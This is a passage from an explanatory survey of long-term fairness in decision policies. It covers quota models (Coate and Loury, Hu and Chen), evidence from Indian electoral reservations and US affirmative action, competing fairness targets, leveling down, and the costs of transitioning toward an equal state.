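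Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. In both groups, 68 percent get the job, but B is less qualified than before the quota, and employers correctly believe this. The quota has to be permanent to preserve B's gains, because if the government withdraws it, employers go back to rejecting B applicants with unclear results, and B's share of successful applicants returns to 27 percent.

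A quota can also remove the stereotype. Suppose the job is worth only 0.5 to workers, and employers gain 0.9 from a qualified worker and lose 1 from an unqualified one. Employers then accept unclear results from any group that is at least 36 percent qualified. The table compares the two cases.

| | Job worth 0.75 | Job worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| W's qualified share | 60% | 40% |
| B's qualified share before the quota | 45% | 30% |
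| Share at which employers accept unclear results | 50% | 36% |
| B after one round of the quota | 44% | 34% |
| B after two rounds | 43% | 37% |
| B eventually, if the quota stays | 40% | 40% |
| B eventually, if the quota ends after two rounds | 45% | 40% |

In the second case, employers at first need to accept only 14 percent of the people in B who fail, so the quota encourages investment overall. After two rounds, employers have their own reasons to accept people in B with unclear results, so the government can withdraw the quota without undoing its effect.

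Coate and Loury prove that a quota must remove the stereotype if a higher standard always means that fewer people get the job, even after workers have adjusted their investment. As a rough rule, they suggest that this holds if the test is a poor guide to who has invested, or if the average worker would find the investment not worth the cost even under the best incentives. The average cost is 0.5 in both cases above, and the benefit of investing can reach 0.6 in the first but only 0.4 in the second, so the second condition holds only in the second case. When a higher standard can mean that more people get the job, patronizing equilibria exist for some payoffs if the disadvantaged group is small enough.

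A regulator therefore can't tell from equal hiring rates whether it is safe to end a quota, because the quota guarantees equal rates in both cases. The regulator would need to know whether employers still apply a lower standard to one group. Coate and Loury assume that regulators usually can't observe this, which is why they study a quota on results instead of a rule requiring equal standards.

Coate and Loury generally prefer to pay workers in the disadvantaged group a bonus for getting the job. In the first case, a bonus of 0.05 would raise B's qualified share from 45 to 48 percent, still too low to change employers' decisions, so B would fall back when the bonus ended. A bonus of 0.10 would raise the share to 51 percent. Employers would then start accepting unclear results, and the government could phase out the bonus while 60 percent of B continued to invest. Paying employers to hire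 from B is riskier because they may lower B's standard too far, as under a quota. But if employers are hiring nobody from a group, a bonus for workers can't encourage its members to invest, because they don't expect to receive it. Coate and Loury think a quota may then be the only way to make progress.

Their results also apply when groups start with different opportunities. If worse schools make it harder for B's members to gain skills, and employers' standards are already so low that lowering them further discourages investment in skills, even a modest quota narrows the gap in jobs but widens the gap in skills.

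### A quota that falls into disuse

Hu and Chen (2017) find a more hopeful result in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* by applying the quota only at the start of a career. In their model, workers first enter a temporary labor market, where employers must hire the same share of each group. They later move to a permanent market, where employers can choose freely based on past performance.

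The groups have the same distribution of ability but different reputations, which depend on how many of their members do good work. A better reputation makes education and training cheaper for a group's next generation, for instance because its members have better access to resources. The quota brings more people from the disadvantaged group into skilled work. Their good results improve the group's reputation, so more of its younger members become qualified, which improves its reputation further.

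Hu and Chen prove that, with the quota in force, the groups reach a unique stable state in which their reputations are equal. As the groups become more alike, the quota changes fewer hiring decisions. Eventually employers would hire equal shares of both groups even without it.

Hu and Chen's quota avoids Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium partly because it covers only entry. Workers hired under a lower entry standard still have to meet the same performance standard as everyone else to get a skilled job in the permanent market. Hu and Chen also assume that employers who must hire equal shares of both groups end up with equally able workers from each. If employers instead set one entry standard for everyone, workers from the disadvantaged group would need more ability to reach it, because training costs them more. The groups could then stay unequal even though employers treated equally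 trained people alike.

Hu and Chen show that if employers always want more skilled workers at the highest wage, the equal state makes the disadvantaged group better off and the other group no worse off than under a single entry standard. If demand is limited, a larger supply of good workers lowers the wage, so this result may not hold.

The proof only covers a labor market with the quota in force. Without the quota, Hu and Chen's model can settle into unequal states as well as equal ones, so ending the quota too early could let the gap between the groups widen again. Even if the quota ends after the groups have become equal, the proof doesn't show that the labor market would correct a lead that one group gained by chance.

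### Women's seats in India

If there is a single equilibrium and a measure makes no lasting change, its benefits should start to disappear as soon as it ends. If there are several equilibria, the benefits may last or even grow. It can take a long time to tell which case applies. In the two-group model, three quarters of the benefit of a one-time training program remains after one round, so evaluators at that point could easily mistake a slow decline for a permanent gain.

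One of the best-known successes comes from India, where some local governments choose seats at random and reserve them for women for one election. In *Do Electoral Quotas Work after They Are Withdrawn?*, Bhavnani (2009) found that women in Mumbai were about five times as likely to win an open seat if it had been reserved in the previous election. Bhavnani (2016) estimated the increase at 17.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 7.0 to 28.8). Because officials chose the seats at random, the earlier reservation very likely caused the increase.

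The Mumbai data suggest two explanations, that the quota brought in women who could win again as incumbents and that it showed parties women could win. An incumbent's advantage ends when she leaves office, which fits a slow return to a single equilibrium. The parties' lesson could last much longer and move them to a new equilibrium in which they keep nominating women. Results from the next election alone can't show which explanation matters more in the long run.

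The effects are much smaller in rural India than in Mumbai. Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies*, examined more than 25,000 local bodies over four election cycles and sixteen years. In Rajasthan, an earlier reservation had no effect on women's later success or reduced it. In Uttar Pradesh, it raised women's chances by 1 to 4 percentage points, from a base of 15 to 19 percent. The study was large enough to detect effects as small as 1.7 to 4 points, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference.

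An earlier version of the rural study suggests why. When the researchers called representatives in reserved seats on their official numbers, male relatives often intercepted the call. If a husband or father holds the real power, voters and parties learn little about how women govern. These results fit a return to the old equilibrium, but they also fit the existence of several equilibria if the quotas were too weak to move villages to a new one.

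### Seats reserved by caste

India also reserves seats in state legislatures for the scheduled castes, the groups once called untouchables. Politicians might withdraw these seats where they expect the castes to lose, which would make a simple comparison of districts that lost and kept them misleading. Bhavnani's 2016 study avoids this problem by using the fact that rounding can cause similar districts to lose or keep a reserved seat. For example, a formula might entitle one district to 1.6 reserved seats and another to 1.5, but each must get a whole number, so the first may receive two and the second one.

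After electoral boundaries were redrawn in 2008, the share of elected politicians from scheduled castes would have been only 2.3 percentage points higher in a district whose seats had all been reserved than in one with no past reservations. The confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 6.0 points, so a modest lasting effect is possible, but one as large as Mumbai's is very unlikely. Bhavnani also followed results for about thirty years after an earlier redrawing in 1974 and estimated an effect of 5.2 points, with an interval from −5.6 to 16. This estimate is probably too high, because Bhavnani had to infer candidates' castes from their names, using a method that exaggerates the effect.

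The seats that opened in 2008 may have been reserved for more than thirty years, so it is hard to argue that the measure was too brief. The problem seems to have been that parties often failed to renominate scheduled-caste incumbents once their seats were open to everyone. This remained true after Bhavnani accounted for differences in age, education, past electoral margins and several other characteristics. Renomination mattered because sitting politicians in Bhavnani's data won 49 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for other candidates.

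The evidence therefore suggests a return to the old equilibrium. An important limitation is that other seats stayed reserved, and parties moved some of the displaced politicians into them. If India ended all its caste reservations at once, parties would lose this option and might nominate more of these politicians for open seats.

### Jobs after the rules end

The strongest evidence for lasting benefits comes from American employers. Executive Order 11246 of 1965 required large federal contractors to make a good-faith effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of qualified local workers. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) used data from 1978 to 2004 to compare workplaces that became contractors and later lost that status with workplaces that never had federal contracts.

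The Black share of employees at future contractors showed no unusual trend before their first contract. It averaged around 14 percent, and five years after the first contract it had risen by about 0.8 percentage points more than elsewhere. In the five years after the last contract, when the requirement no longer applied, it rose by another 0.8 points. The effect was still visible more than a decade later. A slow return to the old equilibrium does not easily explain a benefit that grows for years after a measure ends.

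Miller found little support for the alternative explanation that former contractors kept hiring more Black workers because they hoped to win new contracts. The Black share of a workplace's employees didn't predict whether it became a contractor, and the effect lasted just as well at workplaces that never won another contract.

Coate and Loury's mechanism doesn't explain the result well either, because one employer's contract has little influence on whether workers across a region invest in skills. Miller suggests that the order led employers to improve how they found and assessed applicants, for instance by training personnel staff or building links with schools, and that they kept doing so because it was worthwhile. Miller concludes that the racial makeup of an employer's workforce has multiple equilibria. But an employer that permanently improves its hiring methods has also changed its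 transition probabilities, so the data could equally reflect a single equilibrium that shifted.

Persistence was more modest in police departments. In *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, Miller and Segal (2012) studied American law enforcement agencies that had affirmative action plans imposed on them after discrimination lawsuits. The plans raised Black employment by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends. These gains stopped growing when the plans ended, but did not erode over the next fifteen years. This is consistent with a new equilibrium, but long police careers may also have slowed any return to the old one.

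Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor, in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, found that the same executive order did not raise the Black share of employees at federal contractors that came under it between 2001 and 2014. The 2022 version of their paper used a design based on Miller's and also compared firms on either side of the $50,000 contract threshold for having to write an affirmative action plan. Neither method showed an effect, and even random audits made no difference, which the researchers attribute to weak enforcement. Many later contractors therefore had no gains from the order to preserve, though this doesn't contradict Miller's findings for earlier decades.

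President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 (Smith, 2025, *Trump Rescinds Affirmative Action by Contractors Based on Race, Gender*). Miller's results may be a poor guide to the effects of this change, because the workplaces in that study stopped being contractors one at a time, while the order still applied to many other employers. The rescission removed the requirement for all contractors at once, so unlike one employer's loss of a contract, it could also affect workers' expectations and their reasons to invest in skills.

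## What should be equal

Whether a policy has made two groups equal depends on what one measures. The quota in Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium, for instance, equalizes jobs but widens the gap in qualifications.

A formal target for fairness specifies what quantity to equalize and when to judge it. Fairness can be judged in every round, in the state where the population settles, or over a whole period. For example, a bank could require equal opportunity among each year's applicants, among its applicants at equilibrium, or among everyone who applied over ten years. Rateike and colleagues note that most group criteria are functions of the stationary distribution, so a policymaker can build almost any of them into a search for a long-term policy.

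### The main targets

An early paper, *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2021), adapted two of the usual criteria, demographic parity and equal opportunity, to Markov decision processes. These are Markov chains in which someone's decisions affect the moves between states and earn rewards. Researchers have since proposed many other targets.

In the table, Σ without a subscript sums over rounds, and γ discounts later rounds. As before, μ(x) is the share of a group with score x at equilibrium, ρ(x) is the chance that a member with that score is qualified, and τ(x) is the chance that they are accepted.

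| Target | Formula | View it serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity each round | Acceptance rates: aₜ(A) = aₜ(B) for every t | Equal access for each year's applicants | Takes no account of qualifications or later effects |
| Equal opportunity each round | Acceptance rates among the qualified: eₜ(A) = eₜ(B) for every t | Equal access for each year's qualified applicants | One group can keep having far fewer qualified members |
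| Equal opportunity at equilibrium | e(A) = e(B), where e = Σₓ μ(x)ρ(x)τ(x) / Σₓ μ(x)ρ(x) | Equal access for qualified people in the end | Allows unfair years on the way, and unequal qualification rates |
| Equal score distributions | μ_A(x) = μ_B(x) for every x | Equal standing with institutions | The same score can mean different things |
| Equal qualification rates | q_A = q_B | Equal ability to succeed | Can require permanently unequal acceptance rates |
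| Bounded difference in mean scores | −α ≤ (mean of A − mean of B) ≤ α | Similar standing on average | Averages hide differences within groups |
| Return parity | Expected Σ γᵗ · rewardₜ differs by at most ε | Equal benefit from a system over time | Depends on the choice of reward, and can be impossible |
| Equal long-term benefit rate | (Σ γᵗ · acceptedₜ) / (Σ γᵗ · applicantsₜ) is equal | Equal success over a whole period | Hides when people got accepted and who stopped applying |
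| Qualification gain parity | Expected Σ gainₜ is equal | Equal help from the institution | Leaves the starting gap in place |
| Equal wealth | Mean wealth of A = mean wealth of B | Equal prosperity | One institution controls only part of it |

Two groups with the same distribution of scores may not be equally qualified. Suppose 60 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B have high scores, and 90 percent of A's high scorers can repay a loan but only 80 percent of B's can. If half of the low scorers in each group can repay, 74 percent of A and 68 percent of B are qualified.

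A limit on the difference in mean scores is weaker still. If everyone in A has a score of 600, while half of B has 500 and half has 700, the means are equal, but a bank with a cut-off of 650 would lend to half of B and nobody in A. Jabbari and Wang, who use this target, suggest a stronger version could compare whole distributions. One way to do this is with the earth mover's distance, the average number of points by which scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. In this example it is 100 points.

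Jabbari and Wang also warn that groups can have equal means even when their subgroups are unequal. Suppose Black men and white women average 650, while Black women and white men average 550. If the four subgroups are equally large, both races and both sexes average 600, but two subgroups are 100 points below the other two.

Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced return parity in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*. What it requires depends on what counts as a reward. On a recommendation site, the reward might be user satisfaction. For predictive policing, Chi and colleagues suggest the ratio of crimes officers discover to crimes the system predicts. If a bank used its own profit as the reward, return parity would require it to earn equally from both groups, which could be good or bad for borrowers.

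Return parity is also sometimes impossible. Suppose people with good credit get a reward of 1 each round, people with poor credit get nothing, and nobody's credit changes. If everyone in A has good credit and everyone in B has poor credit, then with γ = 0.9, A's total is 10 and B's is 0 under any policy. In less extreme cases, Chi and colleagues trace the gap to three possible sources. The groups may get different rewards in the same situation, the institution may treat them differently, or they may spend different amounts of time in each situation.

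Equal wealth is the most direct of these targets, and in Eutopia it was the only one that reliably kept the gap between men and women small. But it worked well only for lenders that anticipated how applicants would respond. Palit and colleagues found that lenders using a standard learning method overshot the target. Women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's, and the final gap averaged 745 instead of 46.5.

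### Adding up the rounds

As in the earlier example of two years of loans, suppose an institution accepts 20 percent of applicants from each of two groups, A and B, in the first round and 80 percent in the second. Most of group A applies in the first round, and most of group B applies in the second.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 180 of 900 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Round 2 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
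| Both rounds | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |

The gap is zero in each round, so any sum of gaps is also zero, even though B's applicants were almost three times as likely to succeed overall. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, use a similar case to argue against adding up gaps from separate rounds. They propose the long-term benefit rate, described earlier, which compares the totals in the last row. With only one round, their measure is the ordinary acceptance rate.

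Their main objection is that a sum of gaps gives people in the same group unequal weight. One more acceptance in A raises its rate by a ninth of a percentage point in round 1 and by a full point in round 2. The institution could therefore refuse nine more people from A in round 1 and accept one more in round 2, and the signed gaps would still add up to zero even though A had lost eight places. Xu and colleagues call this temporal discrimination. Their own measure avoids it because an acceptance counts the same however many people apply in that round, apart from the discount for later rounds.

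Equalizing the totals can require leaving places empty, however. If the institution had only 200 places in round 1 and 800 in round 2, A could get at most 300 acceptances, by taking every place in the first round and having all 100 of its applicants accepted in the second. B could fill the other 700 places, so the institution would have to leave 400 of them empty to equalize the totals. It would also have refused everyone from B in the first round.

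Like the yearly rates, the benefit rate can stay equal while people in B gradually stop applying. Xu and colleagues let users of the measure decide what counts as demand, so an institution could count all of a group's qualified members instead of its applicants. It would then need to estimate how many qualified people never applied.

### Gains and starting points

A training program may take in groups that start with very different qualifications, and it seems wrong to blame the program for the whole difference at the end. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, therefore compare how much each group's qualifications improve while the policy is in force. Qualification gain parity requires the expected total gain to be the same in both groups.

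Equal gains preserve the initial gap, which is an obvious weakness of this target. If A rises from 60 to 70 percent qualified and B from 30 to 40, the target is met but B is still 30 points behind. A policy that closes the gap can even fail the target. Suppose both groups in the two-group model respond as A does, and the institution accepts half of each. Both groups settle at 71.4 percent, but A has gained 11.4 points and B 41.4. The policy therefore misses gain parity by 30 points, the size of the gap it closed.

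Lear and Zhang offer a second version that includes the starting gap. They imagine an earlier period in which both groups had the same qualifications and count A's initial lead as a gain. In the last example, A's total becomes 30 + 11.4 = 41.4 points, the same as B's. This version favors policies that close the gap between the groups, although equal totals guarantee equal averages but not equal distributions.

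The institution causes only part of the gap between the groups, and the rest would arise without it. Suppose both groups start at 60 percent qualified, and use the version of group B whose qualified members stay qualified with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9. If the institution accepts half of each group, A gains 11 points and B loses 27, a difference of 38. If it accepted nobody, A would lose 10 points and B would lose 35, a difference of 25. The institution's decisions therefore add 13 points to the gap. This shows how much the institution could achieve merely by avoiding further harm, though it doesn't settle what the institution owes B.

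### Leveling down

An institution can always make two rates equal by lowering the higher one. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this leveling down when it does nothing for the worse-off group. Their example is a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can catch more cancers among Black patients by classifying more of those with uncertain predictions as high risk, but this leads to more unnecessary scans.

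Eventually the harm from false alarms becomes too great. Suppose the program then catches 80 percent of future cancers among Black patients and 90 percent among white patients. The developers can still close the gap by treating some white patients whose risk is uncertain as low risk. The program would then miss another 100 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient would be better off.

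Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that developers often do this unintentionally. A parity criterion requires two rates to match but doesn't set their level. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the criterion, and changing the least certain predictions in both groups reduces accuracy the least. They ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and found that the better-off group's rate fell while the worse-off group's rose. Reports that give only the size of the gap don't show the better-off group's loss.

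In the two-group model, suppose the institution has places for half of the population.

| | Group A qualified | Group B qualified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal acceptance rates (50% of each) | 71.4% | 60.0% | 65.7% |
| Equal qualification rates (accepting 25% of A, 75% of B) | 63.6% | 63.6% | 63.6% |

Equalizing qualifications takes 7.8 points from A and gives B only 3.6. Each place taken from A goes to someone in B, so this is an inefficient transfer rather than leveling down in the strict sense.

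Leveling down in the strict sense can occur when places are not scarce. If the institution accepts half of A and everyone in B, the groups settle at 71.4 and 66.7 percent, and B cannot go any higher. To close the gap, the institution would have to cut A's acceptance rate to a third, which would lower A to 66.7 percent and leave B where it was.

Other targets can also be met by lowering scores. Two groups that each lose 10 points satisfy qualification gain parity. A bank could close a gap in mean scores by lending to people in A who will probably default. With Liu and colleagues' figures, a borrower with a 30 percent chance of repaying loses 82.5 points on average, so if the bank lent to 12 percent of A and each had that chance of repaying, A's mean would fall by about 10 points.

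Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that equalizing targets, including theirs, can lower scores, so they consider only "non-degrading" policies, which never select people when the institution expects both to lose money on them and to lower their scores. This restriction rules out the reckless loans in the last example, but the bank could still hold A back by refusing people who would have repaid.

A more general remedy is to set a minimum for every group, which Mittelstadt and colleagues call leveling up. In the cancer example, the developers could require the program to catch at least 80 percent of future cancers in each group. They would then have no reason to worsen results for white patients.

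A minimum can also show that the institution has too few places when an equality target would not. In the two-group model, bringing both groups to 65 percent qualified would require accepting 29 percent of A and 86 percent of B, or 57 percent of the population. With places for only half the population, the institution could not meet that minimum, but it could fully meet an equality target by bringing both groups to 63.6 percent. However, the minimum is difficult to choose. Accepting half of each group would be enough to meet a minimum of 60 percent, but would leave a gap of 11 points between the groups' qualified shares.

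### Equality or the worst-off group

Philosophers have raised leveling down as an objection to equality itself. A strict egalitarian, who values only equality, has to prefer two groups at 50 percent qualified to one group at 80 percent and the other at 66.7 percent. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that few philosophers hold this view, since most egalitarians also care how well off people are. Other philosophers prefer a different aim. John Rawls's maximin principle favors the arrangement that is best for the worst-off. The priority view gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters is for everyone to have enough, which resembles a minimum rate.

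With places for half of the population, these aims lead to the following lotteries in the two-group model:

| Aim | Accepted, A and B | Qualified, A and B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 68% and 32% | 75.2% and 57.0% | 66.1% |
| Double weight for the worse-off group | 40% and 60% | 68.6% and 61.6% | 65.1% |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 25% and 75% | 63.6% and 63.6% | 63.6% |
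| Equal qualification rates | 25% and 75% | 63.6% and 63.6% | 63.6% |

The last two aims coincide because places are scarce. As long as B is behind, moving a place from A to B helps the worst-off group, and once the groups are equal, any further move would make A the worst-off. Near equality, however, A loses three times as much as B gains from each place moved, so someone who gives B's gains only twice the weight of A's losses would stop before the groups are equal.

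When there are enough places for everyone, the aims no longer all support the same choice. Accepting everybody brings A to 80 percent and B to 66.7, while an egalitarian would keep A at 66.7 as well. Maximin alone ranks these two outcomes equally, because B does equally well in both. Choosing between them takes a further rule, such as doing the best for the next group once the worst-off group can gain no more. The priority view favors accepting everybody, since A gains without making B worse off.

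These comparisons treat each group as if it were a person. Applying the priority view to individuals might lead to a quite different policy, because in any round unqualified people are equally badly off in both groups, and a place helps those in A three times as much. One could reply that unqualified people in B usually wait longer to become qualified and so have worse lives overall. Even if that is right, helping the worst-off group can require a different policy from helping the worst-off people.

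The measure used to judge the results also matters. In Eutopia, a lender that tried to raise the poorer group's average wealth ended with a large gap. Palit and colleagues count this against the lender, but it was not trying to close the gap. Whether it met its own goal depends on how wealthy the poorer group became, which the gap does not show.

### When criteria stop conflicting

Some fairness criteria conflict only because the groups differ. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) look for policies that remove the difference. They consider demographic parity, separation and sufficiency. *Separation* requires qualified people to be accepted at the same rate in both groups, and unqualified people to be accepted at the same rate in both groups. *Sufficiency* requires the share of accepted people who are qualified to be the same in both groups,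 and likewise the share of rejected people who are qualified.

Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B are qualified, and an institution accepts 80 percent of the qualified and 20 percent of the unqualified in each group. These decisions satisfy separation. But the institution accepts 56 people from A and 38 from B, which violates parity. Of the people it accepts, 86 percent from A are qualified, compared with 63 percent from B, which violates sufficiency. When qualification rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no policy can satisfy both separation and sufficiency. If B also had 60 qualified people, the same acceptance rates would satisfy all three criteria.

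If qualification rates are equal across groups, an institution can satisfy all three criteria at once, but equal rates don't guarantee that it will. For example, the unequal lottery that keeps both groups at 63.6 percent qualified satisfies sufficiency but violates parity and separation. Somerstep and colleagues prove that equal qualification rates and all three criteria hold together only if each combination of qualification and acceptance (such as qualified but rejected) is equally common in both groups.

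Whether an institution can achieve this depends on how many ways it can influence people. In one of Somerstep and colleagues' models, an employer sees a single interview result and sets one hiring cut-off per group, and workers decide how much to improve their skills. One group starts with lower skills or finds it harder to improve. Bringing the groups' skills together would require a different cut-off for each group, but equal error rates require the same cut-off for both, so the employer can't achieve both.

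An employer that assesses many skills has more freedom. If workers can improve only some of those skills, the employer can encourage a group to improve by giving more weight to the skills its members can change, and then correct the group's acceptance rates by adjusting the weights on the skills they can't. Somerstep and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist if there are enough skills of both kinds, under assumptions that include normally distributed skills and only one source of disadvantage.

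A second way to influence the result also helps in the two-group model. If the institution can tell who is qualified, it could accept half of the qualified people in each group, along with 25 percent of the unqualified people in A and 75 percent in B. Both groups would stay at 63.6 percent qualified, and equal opportunity would hold in every round. Parity would still fail, because the institution would accept 41 percent of A and 59 percent of B.

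Somerstep and colleagues describe their result as reform without unequal treatment, but the treatment is equal only between groups. The employer weighs the same skills differently in A and B, so two applicants with identical interview results can have different chances because of their group. An applicant who loses out may not care that the overall rates match.

A state can also satisfy every criterion and still be bad. In the two-group model, accepting exactly the qualified people leaves both groups at 50 percent qualified. Parity, separation and sufficiency would all hold, but both groups would be worse off than if the institution filled the same number of places by accepting half of each group by lottery. The lasting support for B described earlier would be better, because an equal lottery would then satisfy all three criteria with both groups at 71.4 percent qualified.

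Somerstep and colleagues' method requires a policymaker to know how people will respond in the long run, and it doesn't account for anything that happens before then. The criteria still conflict for anyone who applies before the groups have become equal.

### Choosing a target

When people mainly need the decision itself, as with a loan for a house, equal opportunity in each round is the best of these targets. A qualified applicant the bank refuses gains little if the group's average improves later. If people can apply again and a delay does little harm, the long-term benefit rate is a reasonable alternative, and it lets the institution adjust to good and bad years. Where refusals discourage people from applying, either rate should cover all the group's qualified members, not only those who apply.

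A school or health program has a stronger reason to look at the condition people end up in, since being educated or healthy is valuable whatever an institution later decides. A minimum for every group fits this purpose better than equality, because it never gives the program a reason to hold anyone back. Equal qualification rates are worth some loss when the gap itself does damage, as in Coate and Loury's model, where it leads employers to set a higher standard for one group. Employers might still do this if both groups met a high minimum but one stayed well ahead.

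Qualification gain parity suits an evaluator who wants to know whether an institution serves its groups equally well, as one might judge a school by its pupils' progress. A government that wants to undo the effects of past exclusion should use the version that includes the starting gap. Equal wealth is a more natural goal for a government than for a single lender, which has little control over inheritance or wages.

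Scores matter most when many institutions rely on them. Lenders use cut-offs, so comparing whole score distributions is more informative than comparing means, though a limit on the difference in means is simple enough for routine monitoring. Return parity works best when the same people use a service repeatedly and its value to them can be measured. Equal opportunity at equilibrium suits a lender that must commit to one policy for many years, provided it has another way to protect people who apply before the population settles.

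An institution can also measure equality without making it the goal. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend using parity measures to diagnose problems, because a gap may mean that the groups are faring differently. The institution can then find out why before choosing whether to change its decisions, offer support or create more places.

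## Fairness on the way to a fair state

An institution that has chosen a long-term target needs time to move the population there, and people keep applying in the meantime. In the two-group model, accepting half of each group by lottery keeps A at 71.4 percent qualified and B at 60 percent. If the institution switches to accepting 25 percent of A and 75 percent of B, the 11.4-point gap shrinks to 8.3 points after one round, 4.4 after three and less than one after eight. Over those eight rounds, it accepts A's applicants a third as often as B's and gives out 200 fewer places per 100 people in A than if it had kept accepting half.

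The institution could also move faster or slower. In the phased course below, it lowers A's acceptance rate and raises B's by five percentage points a round until they reach 25 and 75 percent. In the fast course, it accepts nobody in A and everyone in B for two rounds, then uses those rates. The last two columns add up the gaps over ten rounds, in percentage points.

| Course | Rounds until the qualification gap is below one point | Total of acceptance gaps | Total of qualification gaps |
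|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | Never | 0 | 114 |
| Phased | 10 | 400 | 51 |
| Immediate | 8 | 500 | 29 |
| Fast | 2 | 600 | 6 |

The last three courses look almost equally good if we compare only their qualification rates after ten rounds. Segal, George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations*, object to judging policies by their final state alone. That method rates two policies equally if both reach an unbiased state after 20 rounds, even if one discriminated only in the first round and the other in every round but the last. Segal and colleagues instead score the fairness of each round and take a weighted sum of the scores.

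Which course is least unfair then depends on how the score weights the two gaps. Making no switch is the least unfair course in the table if a point of each gap counts equally, but the fast course is the least unfair if a point of the qualification gap counts ten times as much as a point of the acceptance gap. The weighting still matters in the long run, because the new policy replaces a permanent gap of 11.4 points in qualifications with a permanent gap of 50 points in acceptance. The new policy does better in the long run only if a point of the qualification gap counts more than 4.4 times as much.

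### Who pays, and for what

In this example, A's applicants are worse off and B's benefit from the first round. Other long-term goals disadvantage different people. Rateike and colleagues simulated a lender that wanted as many people as possible to be able to repay, as long as it didn't lose money. In one version, refused applicants took steps to improve their scores, and the lender's best policy was to permanently refuse everyone in the advantaged group, including people very likely to repay. In another version, where refusals did little to change scores, about 80 percent of both groups could eventually repay, but only about 40 percent got loans. In both versions, the lender kept refusing creditworthy people even after the population settled.

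Their policy for maximizing profit under equal opportunity was less extreme, but the groups' chances of getting a loan still differed widely during the first 20 steps. A stricter fairness limit made little difference to the path because it applied only to the final state.

The argument for accepting such burdens is that the harm from equal treatment may last much longer. If equal treatment preserves a gap, the gap affects everyone in the disadvantaged group who ever applies. This argument works best where a temporary policy leads to a state that then sustains itself, as the quota did in Coate and Loury's second case. It is weaker in the two-group model, where A's applicants have to keep bearing the burden.

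The institution may also recover what it gives up. In Segal and colleagues' model of college admissions, innate ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. An advantaged student's chance of graduating equals their ability. A disadvantaged student's chance is their ability multiplied by s, a factor that represents societal bias and equals 1 when there is none. In one version, s rises when the college admits more disadvantaged students, because they serve as role models.

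Suppose the groups are equally large, s is 0.8, and the college can admit 30 percent of applicants. Suppose also that half of next year's s depends on the college and half on outside conditions that are already free of bias.

| | One cut-off for everyone | Equal acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged applicants admitted | 22% | 30% |
| Graduates per 100 applicants, this year's intake | 23.2 | 23.0 |
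| Next year's s | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Graduates per 100 applicants, next year's intake | 24.0 | 25.5 |

A college that plans for one year prefers the single cut-off, while one that plans for two gives up a fraction of a graduate per 100 applicants now to gain 1.5 the following year. Segal and colleagues find the same pattern in their simulations, where colleges that gave more weight to the future adopted fairer policies without any fairness requirement. Over a short period these policies seemed to sacrifice graduates for fairness, but over a long one they served both goals.

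However, bias may respond to how well admitted students do rather than how many are admitted. Segal and colleagues include this possibility because people may think less of a group whose members get in under a lower standard. With the same figures, s would then rise to 0.94 under the single cut-off but only to 0.90 under equal acceptance rates. With equal acceptance rates, the college would therefore have fewer graduates this year and also reduce bias more slowly.

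### Reasons not to wait

Better prospects for later applicants do not compensate the people the institution refuses during a transition. The problem is worst in the fast course, which has the smallest total gap in qualifications because it gives A's applicants no chance of a place in the first two rounds. If each person can apply only once, the phased course is easier to defend, since nobody suddenly loses most of their prospects.

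The forecast may also be wrong. Suppose B was at 60 percent because of a recession, and its members actually respond to acceptance as strongly as A's. An equal lottery would then have brought both groups to 71.4 percent without putting either group's applicants at a disadvantage. The unequal rates instead bring A down to 63.6 percent and B up to 76.5 percent, so they disadvantage A's applicants and create a new inequality.

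A policy can itself make a correct forecast wrong. Rateike and colleagues warn that people may change their behavior if an institution neglects their immediate needs in favor of a distant goal. The transition probabilities then change, and the policy no longer leads to the intended state. For example, if some of the qualified people refused in A gave up, and the probability that those refused stay qualified fell from 0.9 to 0.85, A would settle at 56 percent, almost eight points behind B. One-time subsidies can reduce people's need to react this way, but an institution can't assume that those who are worse off in the short term will wait patiently for the result.

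### Enforcing both kinds of fairness

Hu and colleagues developed a method that enforces fairness in each period while steering toward equal distributions of scores. It adds one mechanism for each kind of fairness to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in which a simulated bank tries out decisions and gradually makes those with better results more likely.

The first corrects individual decisions. The program assigns each applicant a probability of approval and draws a decision at random from it. It then checks whether the opposite decision would be fairer, given how it has treated the last 300 or so applicants. If so, it reverses the decision, provided that the two options were close enough:

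|P(decision drawn) − P(opposite decision)| < τ

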